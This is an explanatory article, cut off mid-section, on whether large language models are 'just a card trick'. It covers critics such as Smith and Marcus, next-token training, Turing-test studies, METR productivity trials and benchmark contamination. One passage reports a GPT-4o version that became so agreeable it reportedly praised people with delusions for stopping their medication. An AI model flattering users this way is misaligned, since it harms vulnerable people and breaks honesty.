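# Are Large Language Models "Just a Card Trick"? How the Objection Has Fared Since ChatGPT

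## What the objection claims and how language models work

The card-trick objection holds that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce word patterns that only look like intelligence, in the way that a card trick only looks like magic. A spectator at a card trick sees an effect, such as the chosen card turning up in a sealed envelope, but not the method, and infers a power that nobody in the room has. Once the spectator learns the method, they stop believing in the power, though the effect has not changed. According to the objection, fluent text is the effect, statistics about words are the method, and intelligence is the power that readers wrongly infer.

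Gary N. Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, put the objection in almost those terms in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. In *The AI Illusion*, published by Mind Matters, he likened GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI had introduced in 2020, to "a performance by a good magician", which people can enjoy while knowing it is an illusion. Mind Matters is a website of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, part of the Discovery Institute in Seattle. Its editors profess a perspective that "values the unique capabilities of human beings", so they are not neutral, though that doesn't determine whether the objection is right.

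Smith's evidence came from asking GPT-3 common-sense questions. In January 2022 he asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. The answers contradicted one another, and one said the stairs were safe because they curve outwards. In March the same question got a sensible answer, so he tried new ones. When he asked whether it is easier to catch a banana or an angry cat, GPT-3 chose the banana because bananas are smaller than cats. When he asked about a box or an angry cat, it chose the box because boxes are larger than cats. Both choices are right but the reasons contradict each other, which is roughly what one would expect from a system that produces sentences that look like reasons without checking them. When the answers improved overnight, Smith concluded that OpenAI's contractors were rewriting them by hand. He later said that he had been mistaken,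 and OpenAI told a reporter that it hired nobody to edit generated answers.

His article ends with the Mechanical Turk, the chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in the 1770s with room in the cabinet for a human chess master. This example fits slightly awkwardly with the comparison to a magician, because the Turk really did beat people at chess and the audience was wrong only about who was playing. The claim that GPT-3 has no intelligence is a different objection from the claim that its intelligence belongs to the people who wrote its training text.

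Three months later Gary Marcus made the objection more bluntly in *Nonsense on Stilts*. Fortune (2022), which dates his post to June 12, describes him as a former New York University psychology professor and a leading critic of much current AI. He was answering Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Marcus wrote of LaMDA and GPT-3: "All they do is match patterns, draw from massive statistical databases of human language." He called LaMDA an attempt at the best possible autocomplete and compared such systems to people who play Scrabble in a language they cannot read. (Smith had made the same comparison, citing Nigel Richards, who won French-language championships without knowing what the words meant.) Marcus could be right that LaMDA was not sentient without being right about its intelligence. The comparison to conjuring returned in the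 title of Newcomer's podcast episode with Marcus about the affair, *Nothing More Than a Magic Trick*, though the title is not a quotation from him.

Critics kept making the comparison after newer models had replaced the ones that prompted it. In December 2023, a writer in Mind Matters (2023) credited language models with a magical ability to create an illusion of intelligence, and tried to break the illusion with an altered version of a famous probability puzzle. Mind Matters' *The Large Language Model (LLM) "Superpower" Illusion Dies Hard* (2025) moved from stage magic to psychics, comparing belief in language models with J. B. Rhine's card tests for extrasensory perception. In November 2025, Mind Matters' *Illusions* (2025) made the case again, against James Somers, who had argued in the *New Yorker* that the models were becoming intelligent.

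### Predicting the next token

Marcus's "autocomplete" is a fair name for the task these systems are first trained on. A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values (parameters) that engineers tune on a very large body of text. Its input and output are tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed list. Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token on the list comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. If the list had 32,000 tokens, then without any information to favor one token over another, each would get a probability of 0.00003125.

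The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability, which Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2024) write in their lecture notes as a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In an example with invented numbers, where each word is one token, a model gives "cats" a probability of 0.01 as the first word, "chase" 0.05 after "cats", and "mice" 0.4 after "cats chase". The probability of the whole text is then 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0002. If "democracy" has a probability of 0.00001 after "cats chase", then "cats chase democracy" has a probability of 0.000000005, which is forty thousand times lower. If every token were equally likely, each text would have a probability of about 3 in 100 trillion.

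In training, the network receives existing text, and an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as a sum of logarithms, where θ stands for the parameters and xₜ for the token at position t:

J(θ) = Σ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The logarithms turn a long product of tiny numbers into a sum that a computer can handle. In the cats example, the logarithms are about −4.6, −3.0 and −0.9, which add up to −8.5. Better prediction moves the total up towards zero. To write, the model draws one token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The draw is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different days, which may be part of what misled Smith.

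The idea is decades older than chatbots. *RLP* (2025), a paper on training methods, traces it to Claude Shannon in 1951 and to the neural network version by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2003. Early models could rely on counting. If each word depends only on the word before it, as Wiegmann and colleagues assume for a simplified model, a table of word pairs is enough, and "matching patterns" describes the method completely. Counting doesn't work for long passages. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens, so a table of every longer context is infeasible, and most long passages given to a model are new to it. The network therefore has to compute something that also applies to text it wasn't trained on.

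It is hard to determine what the model computes, because the training objective specifies which predictions are rewarded but not how the model should arrive at them. The comparison with conjuring is not quite right here, because a conjuror knows how the trick works, whereas the engineers know the training procedure and have to investigate afterwards what it produced. Given the text "Ana put her keys in the drawer, then moved them to her coat. The keys are now in her", a network that kept track of the keys would predict "coat", but so would one that simply favoured whichever container came last. *RLP* asserts in passing that predicting tokens across enough text gives a model semantic structure, and objectors deny it. The correct prediction "coat" is compatible with both views.

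### The later stages of training

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents, so if someone types a question, it may well continue with a second question. Developers then teach it to answer through instruction training, in which they train it on requests paired with good replies. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that this stage uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, on text that people have chosen for the purpose.

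Developers often train models further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers then train the first network to produce answers that the second rates highly. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) contrasts these learned rewards with a newer kind based on fixed rules. OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions with the help of about 40 contractors, whom Smith took for ghostwriters. The contractors had supplied training material but were not writing the model's replies to users.

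The newer kind of reward belongs to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Here no human judges the answer. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* describes the set-up as a collection of questions q with known answers a. The model produces a response o, a checking program V compares the response with the known answer, and the reward is

r = V(o, a)

Training raises the average reward. If the question is 17 × 24, the program can give a reward of 1 to a response that ends in 408 and 0 to any other. The model makes many attempts, and whatever steps led to 408 become more probable next time. Those steps don't have to appear in any existing text, so after this stage it is no longer accurate to say that the model has learned only to imitate what people wrote, though it still writes one token at a time from a table of probabilities. An objector can reply that the reward only selects among patterns the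 model had already learned in pretraining. That might be true, but it has to be tested by experiment, because the description of the method doesn't settle it.

This stage has become more important, especially with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, says that capability gains increasingly come from work done after pretraining. A critique of "next-word predictors" made in 2022 is therefore about somewhat different systems than the same critique made in 2026.

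Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, arithmetic problems, or programming problems with tests that check the code. A score records only how well a model did on those tasks. Researchers need a separate argument to show that it measures the ability the benchmark is named after, and the best-known attack on language models began by doubting that it does.

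### The stochastic parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru co-led a team on the ethics of AI at Google. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it, and the dispute ended with her departure in December 2020. Much of the paper is about the energy that training uses, prejudice in text from the web, and datasets too large to document.

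Its case against understanding has two parts, one of which is empirical. BERT, a Google language model, had achieved the best results to date on benchmarks such as GLUE, a set of English tests meant to measure language understanding. Bender and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed accidental clues from test questions, and they conclude that the models had been exploiting those clues. This is good evidence about those models on those tests, but anyone can repeat the exercise on a newer model and may get a different result.

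The other part is an argument from principle that a model has no access to meaning, because language pairs forms with meanings and the training data contain only forms. Readers don't notice the lack because they interpret any text by imagining who wrote it and what that person was trying to convey, even when nobody was trying to convey anything. On this view, a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine, with no reference to what they mean.

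That argument has a stronger conclusion than the first, and its weak step is the one from the data to the network. Texts are only marks, but it doesn't follow that nothing about the world can be recovered from a very large number of them. Whether a given network has recovered anything is a question about the network. The premise is also out of date for many later models, which train on images as well as text, and on rewards from people and checking programs. A defender might say that images and rewards are just more forms, but that would have to be argued, and the 2021 paper was not about such systems.

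### Five claims in one objection

Comparisons of language models to a magician, a parrot or autocomplete combine several claims. It helps to separate these claims and state in advance what would count against each, because people in this field often revise their standards after seeing the results. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes how people decided that chess was only a game with well-defined rules after IBM's Deep Blue beat the human champion, and how they dismissed Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as a parlor trick.

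The audience claim is that the person reading the output supplies the apparent intelligence. Marcus and Ernest Davis named this weakness the Gullibility Gap, and Marcus likens it to seeing Mother Teresa in a cinnamon bun. Bender and colleagues write that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". People have long been ready to imagine that objects can speak. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) open the chapter on language models in *Speech and Language Processing* with the legend of Michelangelo tapping his statue of Moses on the knee and ordering it to speak. Success that no reader has to judge would count against the claim, because a sympathetic reader cannot make code pass its tests or make a sum correct. The claim could still hold for a chatbot's apparent friendship even if it fails for its arithmetic.

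The recall claim is that models repeat or recombine their training text and so fail on problems they have not seen. In a small test of this, Smith asked GPT-3 whether to start a campfire with a box or a match, after it had correctly answered the same question about a match or a bat. The model went back to replying that it depends. Good results on problems written after training ended, or kept private, would be evidence against the claim, provided the model still does well when the names and numbers change. Results on old public tests are much weaker evidence because the questions or answers may be in the training data, which researchers call contamination. But if "recombining" includes every new solution made of familiar steps, it also includes much of human mathematics, and no result could count against the claim.

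The no-model claim is that nothing in the system represents what the words are about. Bender and colleagues state it without qualification when they deny that generated text rests on any model of the world. Right answers are weak evidence against the claim, as the example of Ana's keys shows, so researchers have to look for an internal representation, meaning a pattern of activity in the network that tracks some feature of the subject matter and affects the output. In the keys example, they would first have to find activity that varies with where the keys are. They would then have to change that activity to the pattern that goes with the drawer, without changing the text, and see whether the model now writes "drawer".

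The ceiling claim is a forecast that the method has a limit and that gains in capability will level off. Marcus leaned that way in 2022 when he doubted that LaMDA and its relatives would play any important role in the future of AI. Bender and colleagues did not commit to it. They expected models to keep growing as long as size went with performance, but doubted that this led anywhere near understanding. Continued gains on tests where models still have room to improve would count against the claim. When the best models all score near the maximum, a benchmark is saturated, and a flat line then reflects the test. "The method" is ambiguous, though. If returns from pretraining shrink while reinforcement learning keeps overall capability rising, one side can reasonably say that the ceiling was real and the other that it made no practical difference.

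The last claim, about understanding, is that a language model does not understand, however well it performs. If understanding consists of what a system can do, tests can provide evidence about the claim, but it adds little to the ones above. If understanding requires something beyond performance, such as an intention to communicate or an experience of the things words name, then a perfect score is no evidence against the claim, and it may be impossible to test through behaviour at all. Only an argument about what understanding requires could then undermine it, perhaps with help from findings about the network's inner workings.

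Slow Boring's *We're asking the wrong question about AI sentience*, a 2022 reply to Marcus, warns against a standard that no machine can meet because no human provably meets it either. The writer's small son used "banana" for yogurt and for toys he wanted. The writer learned how botanists sort bananas from plantains only at 41, and nobody had ever accused him of not knowing what a banana was. This seems a fair warning against demanding too much. His other example is Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whose weather forecasts plainly mean something although nobody thinks Siri is sentient. That is a good reply to Marcus's statement that the output means nothing at all. It is a weaker reply to the claim that language models don't understand, since a printed railway timetable also means something without understanding anything.

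### The main models by date

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Its rival Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, according to Reuters's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026).

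## Whether people see intelligence that is not there

Baldur Bjarnason, a software engineer and web designer, made a detailed case for the audience claim in a July 2023 essay. He had noticed that people won over by chatbots sounded like people won over by psychics, with the same mixture of awe and dread, and he proposed that the effect arises in the same way. A year later, in *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, Marcus called the essay a "fantastic analysis" of something that had long baffled him.

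In cold reading, a psychic who knows nothing about a client makes statements that sound personal but fit almost everybody, such as "you tend to be hard on yourself". Psychologists call these Forer or Barnum statements. Some cover both possibilities, such as "you are calm, but you can get very angry when someone provokes you". A psychic can also make many guesses in a row, because clients remember the hits and forget the misses.

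Bjarnason finds a chatbot counterpart for each stage of the performance. The audience selects itself, since people who doubt chatbots mostly don't use them for long. Publicity then sets expectations, and warnings that it is "early days" excuse any mistakes. Most users take one answer and leave, but some stay to talk and get replies that sound specific to them but are, he argues, statistically generic. These users connect the replies to their own situation, ask something else, and become more convinced each time a reply seems to fit. He thinks clever people are susceptible too, because they are good at inventing reasons why what they see must be real.

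Bjarnason doesn't think anybody planned this. Psychics can fool themselves too, and he retells the story of an astrologer who got a delighted reaction to a horoscope and later realized he had cast it wrongly. With chatbots, he suspects the cause is training on human preferences. If hurried, low-paid raters judge answers mostly by tone, developers are rewarding confident text that people like, whether or not it is right.

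Some experimental evidence supports the part about expectations. Scientific American described an experiment in which 300 people assessed an AI program as a source of mental health support. Researchers told one group that the program had no motives, another that its training had given it empathy, and a third that it was manipulative. People tended to find what the researchers had told them to expect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that describing a model as a companion changes which mental capacities people think it has. Expectations therefore affect what people see in a model, but neither study shows how much of what people see comes from the model itself.

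The weak step in Bjarnason's argument is its use of "generic" in two senses. A Forer statement is generic because it would suit nearly any client. A chatbot's reply is generic in that it is statistically probable given what the user typed, and it may be useless to anyone who typed something else. After "17 × 24 =", for example, a good model's most probable continuation is 408, which is wrong for almost every other question. Swapping replies between users would be one way to tell the two apart. Two people who asked whether they were too hard on themselves might not notice the swap, but people who asked about different faults in different programs would notice immediately.

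*A psychic's con*, a reply to Bjarnason on Freethought Blogs, contains an example of each kind. The writer had been polishing a blade of tamahagane, a traditional Japanese steel, with ugly results. ChatGPT answered that this steel needs different polishing stones from the one the writer had trained on, and listed stones to try next. A human expert agreed about the steel, and the pattern along the blade's edge later stood out clearly. This is one anecdote with no comparison, but a psychic would avoid naming a stone, because the blade might come out worse. The writer also got a blunt personal reading from the chatbot and found it "brutal" and true. People react to Forer statements in the same way, so this second example, if anything, supports Bjarnason.

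### ELIZA and the Turing test

ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, is a good precedent for the audience claim. It looked for patterns in what the user typed and filled in templates to reply, and with a script named DOCTOR it played a psychotherapist. Such a rule can turn "I am unhappy" into "How long have you been unhappy?" without any information about what unhappiness is. Users still attributed human qualities to the program, and the tendency to do this with simple systems is now called the "ELIZA effect".

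ELIZA shows that people can supply nearly all of the intelligence they see in a program. To find out whether they also do this with newer systems, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego had the same judges assess both them and ELIZA using the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with an unseen partner, called a witness, and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine.

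*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) analyzed 4,730 games in which a volunteer from social media talked to either a person or a program for up to five minutes and then judged whether it was human. Interrogators judged real people to be human in 66% of games. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games with its most successful instructions and 6% with its least successful. ELIZA was judged human in 22% of games, compared with 20% for the best result from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

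ELIZA's lead over GPT-3.5 is too small to mean much. ELIZA played 171 games and GPT-3.5 played 79, and the standard error of the difference is more than five percentage points. In interrogators' first games the order was reversed, with 15% for ELIZA and 26% for GPT-3.5, though from only 39 and 19 games. Still, it reflects badly on the Turing test that a program from the 1960s could do about as well as a language model.

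ELIZA's result less clearly supports the claim that people see intelligence that is not there. Jones and Bergen suggest that ELIZA did well partly because it lacked the wordiness and helpfulness that people associate with chatbots, and some interrogators said it seemed "too bad" to be a current AI model. Those interrogators noticed that it lacked intelligence and wrongly concluded that they were talking to a person.

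*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports a further experiment with a single witness per game, in which interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used the harder three-party test. The interrogator talked to a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to choose which was the person. Random guessing would give each program 50%. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 paid workers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform for research. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

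Some of the models received only basic instructions and background information. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, rarely writes more than five words and never ends a sentence with a period. Each figure is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the program over the real person.

| Program | Students | Prolific workers | Both |
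|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human, over a real person, nearly three times out of four. The same interrogators usually recognized ELIZA as a machine, so they weren't simply credulous, and whatever GPT-4.5 was doing went well beyond ELIZA's rules.

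But the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the network any more intelligent. The persona even included an instruction not to show extensive knowledge of the world. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and they most often cited the witness's writing style to explain their choices. Because computers have been good at arithmetic for so long, people now see ignorance as human, and a witness not knowing something was one of the more reliable reasons for a verdict.

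Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures humanlikeness and only indirectly, if at all, intelligence. They deny that the models won by mere tricks, because to win a game a model has to seem more human than a real person. This doesn't seem quite right. If interrogators judge mostly by style, a model with a convincing style can beat a real person who types stiffly. The experiment does show that a program can stand in for a stranger in a short text conversation without the other party noticing, which matters a great deal for fraud. It can't settle the audience claim, because its scores are based entirely on the audience's impressions.

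Knowing about language models has not consistently helped people detect them, whereas learning how a card trick works usually ends the illusion. In the 2023 experiment, people who knew more about the models were somewhat better at detecting them, and players improved with practice. In the 2025 experiment, neither knowledge of the models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect on detection.

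### Believed and measured speed

A wrong guess about a stranger after five minutes is fairly forgivable. In 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, found better evidence for Bjarnason. Experts misjudged how much a model helped them in their own work, even after many hours of using it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 programmers. Each worked on a large open-source project to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which averaged about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's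 Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers wanted the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI allowed. Outside experts overestimated AI's benefit even more, with 34 economists forecasting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists a saving of 38%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

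The programmers logged their own hours, so the measurement isn't wholly independent of them. The trial compares their overall impression with the total of their task-by-task records. The researchers also had screen recordings, and other ways of measuring the time gave similar results. The programmers were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones (their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6), but they misjudged how the AI affected their speed.

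Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, an article for IBM, that the study does not fully explain why they were wrong. The trial does show that skilled users can sincerely misreport even the direction of an effect, but not that the models had no ability. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution on several of these projects, though it left out tests and documentation. They also warn against generalizing from experts working on huge projects they know well. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Google in which 96 engineers did a complex task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error.

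Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat its measurement with newer tools, but had difficulty doing so. METR (2026) reported in February that the second experiment had 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first experiment, AI now seemed to cut working time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero.

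Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. Since the missing people and tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, METR thinks the real speedup is likely larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence about the size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions its author deliberately chose to lean high.

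The refusals may only show how strong the illusion has become, as a supporter of Bjarnason could say, but the programmers could equally be right this time, because the tools had changed. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Surveys can't reliably measure people's gains from AI either. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast at their tasks but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Both could be true, because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as making a nonessential dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them,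 and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

The same thing came up at Anthropic that autumn. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR dismissed the guesses as very weak evidence.

### When a program scores the answer

In all these cases, a person's impression was at some point used in place of a measurement. The main reply to the audience claim is that this is often unnecessary. A test is impression-scored if somebody reads the output and decides how good it seems, and outcome-scored if the result doesn't depend on what any reader thinks. Running code against tests is outcome-scored, and so is checking a mathematical proof with a proof checker, a program that verifies each step.

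Suppose somebody asks a model for a program that counts the days between two dates. A second program runs the code against twenty tests that the model was never given, and the code passes only if all its answers are correct. From February 28 to March 1, for example, the answer should be 1 in 2023 and 2 in 2024, a leap year. In 1900 it should be 1, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

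None of the psychic's techniques work when a program tests the code a model has written. The code has to return a number, so its answer can't be vague or cover two possibilities at once. Making many guesses doesn't help when the tests count misses as well as hits, and hidden tests give no reaction to read. The checking program has no hopes or expectations that could lead it to reinterpret a wrong answer as a deep one. Luck isn't a plausible explanation either, because someone with a one-in-ten chance of passing each of twenty independent tests would pass them all, on average, once in 10²⁰ attempts. If the code passes, the ability to produce working code for that task came from somewhere other than the reader.

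Passing a test on dates shows that the model's success is not merely imagined by observers. The answers may still have come from memory, as the recall claim holds. Passing also leaves open whether the model understands dates, since some philosophers hold that no behavior can show thought.

Outcome-scored tests cover only what a program can score. METR (2025) regretted that many readers applied its findings on the length of tasks AI can complete to all tasks, when it had meant only automatically scored software tasks. Code that passes every test can still be hard to maintain, or can address a problem nobody has. People can also read too much into an accurate score. The programmers in METR's trial were using models with excellent benchmark results, which may have encouraged them to expect help they didn't get.

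The audience claim therefore remains largely persuasive wherever the user is the only judge, as in open conversation, companionship, emotional support, and praise for a draft or a business plan. It also applies to some advice. A programmer can test advice about a bug within minutes, but people who follow advice about whether to leave a job or a marriage may never find out whether it was good, and they have a strong motive to believe it was.

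Bjarnason's suspicion about training is also most plausible here. Training on human preferences rewards a model for the impression it makes, and people sometimes prefer the answer that flatters them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become so agreeable that, by some accounts, it praised people with apparent delusions for stopping their medication.

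## Whether models repeat answers from their training text

A model's answers may come from memory even when a program scores them. A student who saw the exam questions in advance may get full marks without knowing the subject, and the examiner can't tell from the answers alone. The recall claim is that language models are in that student's position.

Researchers can test this by writing new questions like those in an old public test and comparing the scores. They can also take a well-known question and change a detail that changes the answer. A model that only recited would do very badly on both tests. A small drop would suggest that the model relies partly on familiar material but can also answer questions without it.

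### The three-card problem

Gary Smith, who had compared GPT-3 to a magician, proposed a test of this sort in June 2023, based on a card puzzle. In the standard version, a box contains one card that is red on both sides, one that is blue on both sides, and one that is red on one side and blue on the other. Somebody draws a card at random, looks at one side at random, and sees red. What is the probability that the other side is red too?

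Many people say 1/2, because two of the cards have a red side. But the box contains three red sides, each equally likely to be the one on view, and two of them belong to the red-red card. The answer is therefore 2/3. Bayes' rule, which weighs each card by how likely it was to show red, gives the same result:

P(red-red | red seen) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0) = 2/3

Adding a second red-red card gives the box five red sides, four of which have red on the back, so the answer becomes 4/5. With n red-red cards and one red-blue card, the answer is 2n/(2n + 1), or 6/7 for three red-red cards. A system that counted red sides would get every version right, but one that had only stored "2/3" as the answer to the three-card problem would be right only on the original.

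In Mind Matters' *The LLM Deep Fake*, Smith instead replaced the red-blue card with a red-green one and asked for the probability that the back was green, which is 1/3. ChatGPT had answered 0% in April. When he asked three more times in June, it answered 1, 2/3 and 1/2. That November, in Mind Matters' *LLMs Are Still Faux Intelligence*, he wrote that changing the colors or the number of cards shows that a model can find the standard problem in its database but can't reason about it.

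ChatGPT clearly failed, but Smith's explanation doesn't fit his own example very well. Changing blue to green on the mixed card doesn't change the answer, so a model that recited the standard solution with the new color would have been right. ChatGPT instead answered 1, arguing that the card couldn't be the red-red one because a red side had been seen. This is terrible reasoning, but it isn't a recitation of the famous answer. Adding a card would have been a better test of recall.

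Smith also predicted that OpenAI would eventually tweak ChatGPT to get this question right, and that the model would still fail new variations. He was right that success on a published puzzle is weak evidence, even if nobody tweaks anything, because once the puzzle and its solution are on the web, the next model may well train on both.

### How test questions get into training data

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating, because developers gather training text from the web, where researchers also publish their benchmarks for others to use. Ananya reports in the Science News article *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP, were in GPT-4's training data.

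Developers try to filter test questions out of the training text. They commonly delete any passage that shares too many runs of consecutive words with a benchmark, and some also delete passages that a second program rates as too similar in content. Matching words can miss reworded questions. In one school problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). A web page with the same problem about Maria and her postcards might share no long run of words with the original and still reveal the whole method.

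Outsiders usually can't look for the questions themselves, because developers seldom disclose their training data. They can, however, measure how predictable a model finds a test question, since models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took the sum of logarithms that pretraining maximizes, with xᵢ for the token at position i, and divided it by the number of characters, c:

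(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Dividing by c allows comparison between questions of different lengths and between models that split text into different tokens. The closer the result is to zero, the more predictable the question was to the model. Another method is to give a model the opening of a question and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A long exact continuation is hard to explain except by memory, whereas a high probability may only mean that the question is written in ordinary language. Neither method shows whether a model could have solved the problem without having seen it before, so researchers wrote new problems.

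### Fresh school problems

The James problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By June 2024, the best models' reported scores on it were above 95%. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wanted to know how much of this success came from memorizing the answers. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. In one of them, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 in total, so he has to sell them at $44 each.

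The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, and the researchers checked this more carefully than usual. They matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. People paid to find the odd one out among four old problems and one new one succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two older models trained only on text from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

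Scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, which confirms that some published results were inflated. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could still solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of them, though none could have been in its training data. The strict claim that models can only repeat answers they have seen was therefore already false for school arithmetic in 2024.

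The leading models might have done well because their developers filtered the training data carefully, or because they could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for its largest model alone. The argument is sensible, but it rests on one company's models.

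Contamination also explained less of the inflation than one might expect. How predictable the old questions were to a model had a correlation of only 0.36 with how far its score dropped. The questions were fairly unpredictable to a Mistral variant trained for math, yet its score was among the most inflated. Its developers had used automated feedback on solution steps, which might have taught it the right steps without exposing it to the questions. The Llemma models showed minimal inflation, even though their published training data included a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also raise a score in two ways that searching the training data for test questions would not catch: collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark, and releasing whichever version of a model scores best.

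### Familiar problems with a detail changed

A model can still solve fresh problems of the same kind by following a familiar template. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely models depend on the details of a problem. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 versions of the 100-question test.

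Of the 25 models, 21 scored better on the original questions than they typically did on the altered ones. Changing names lowered scores less than changing numbers did. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, so this part of the result is consistent with GSM1k, which also found the problem mostly in weaker models.

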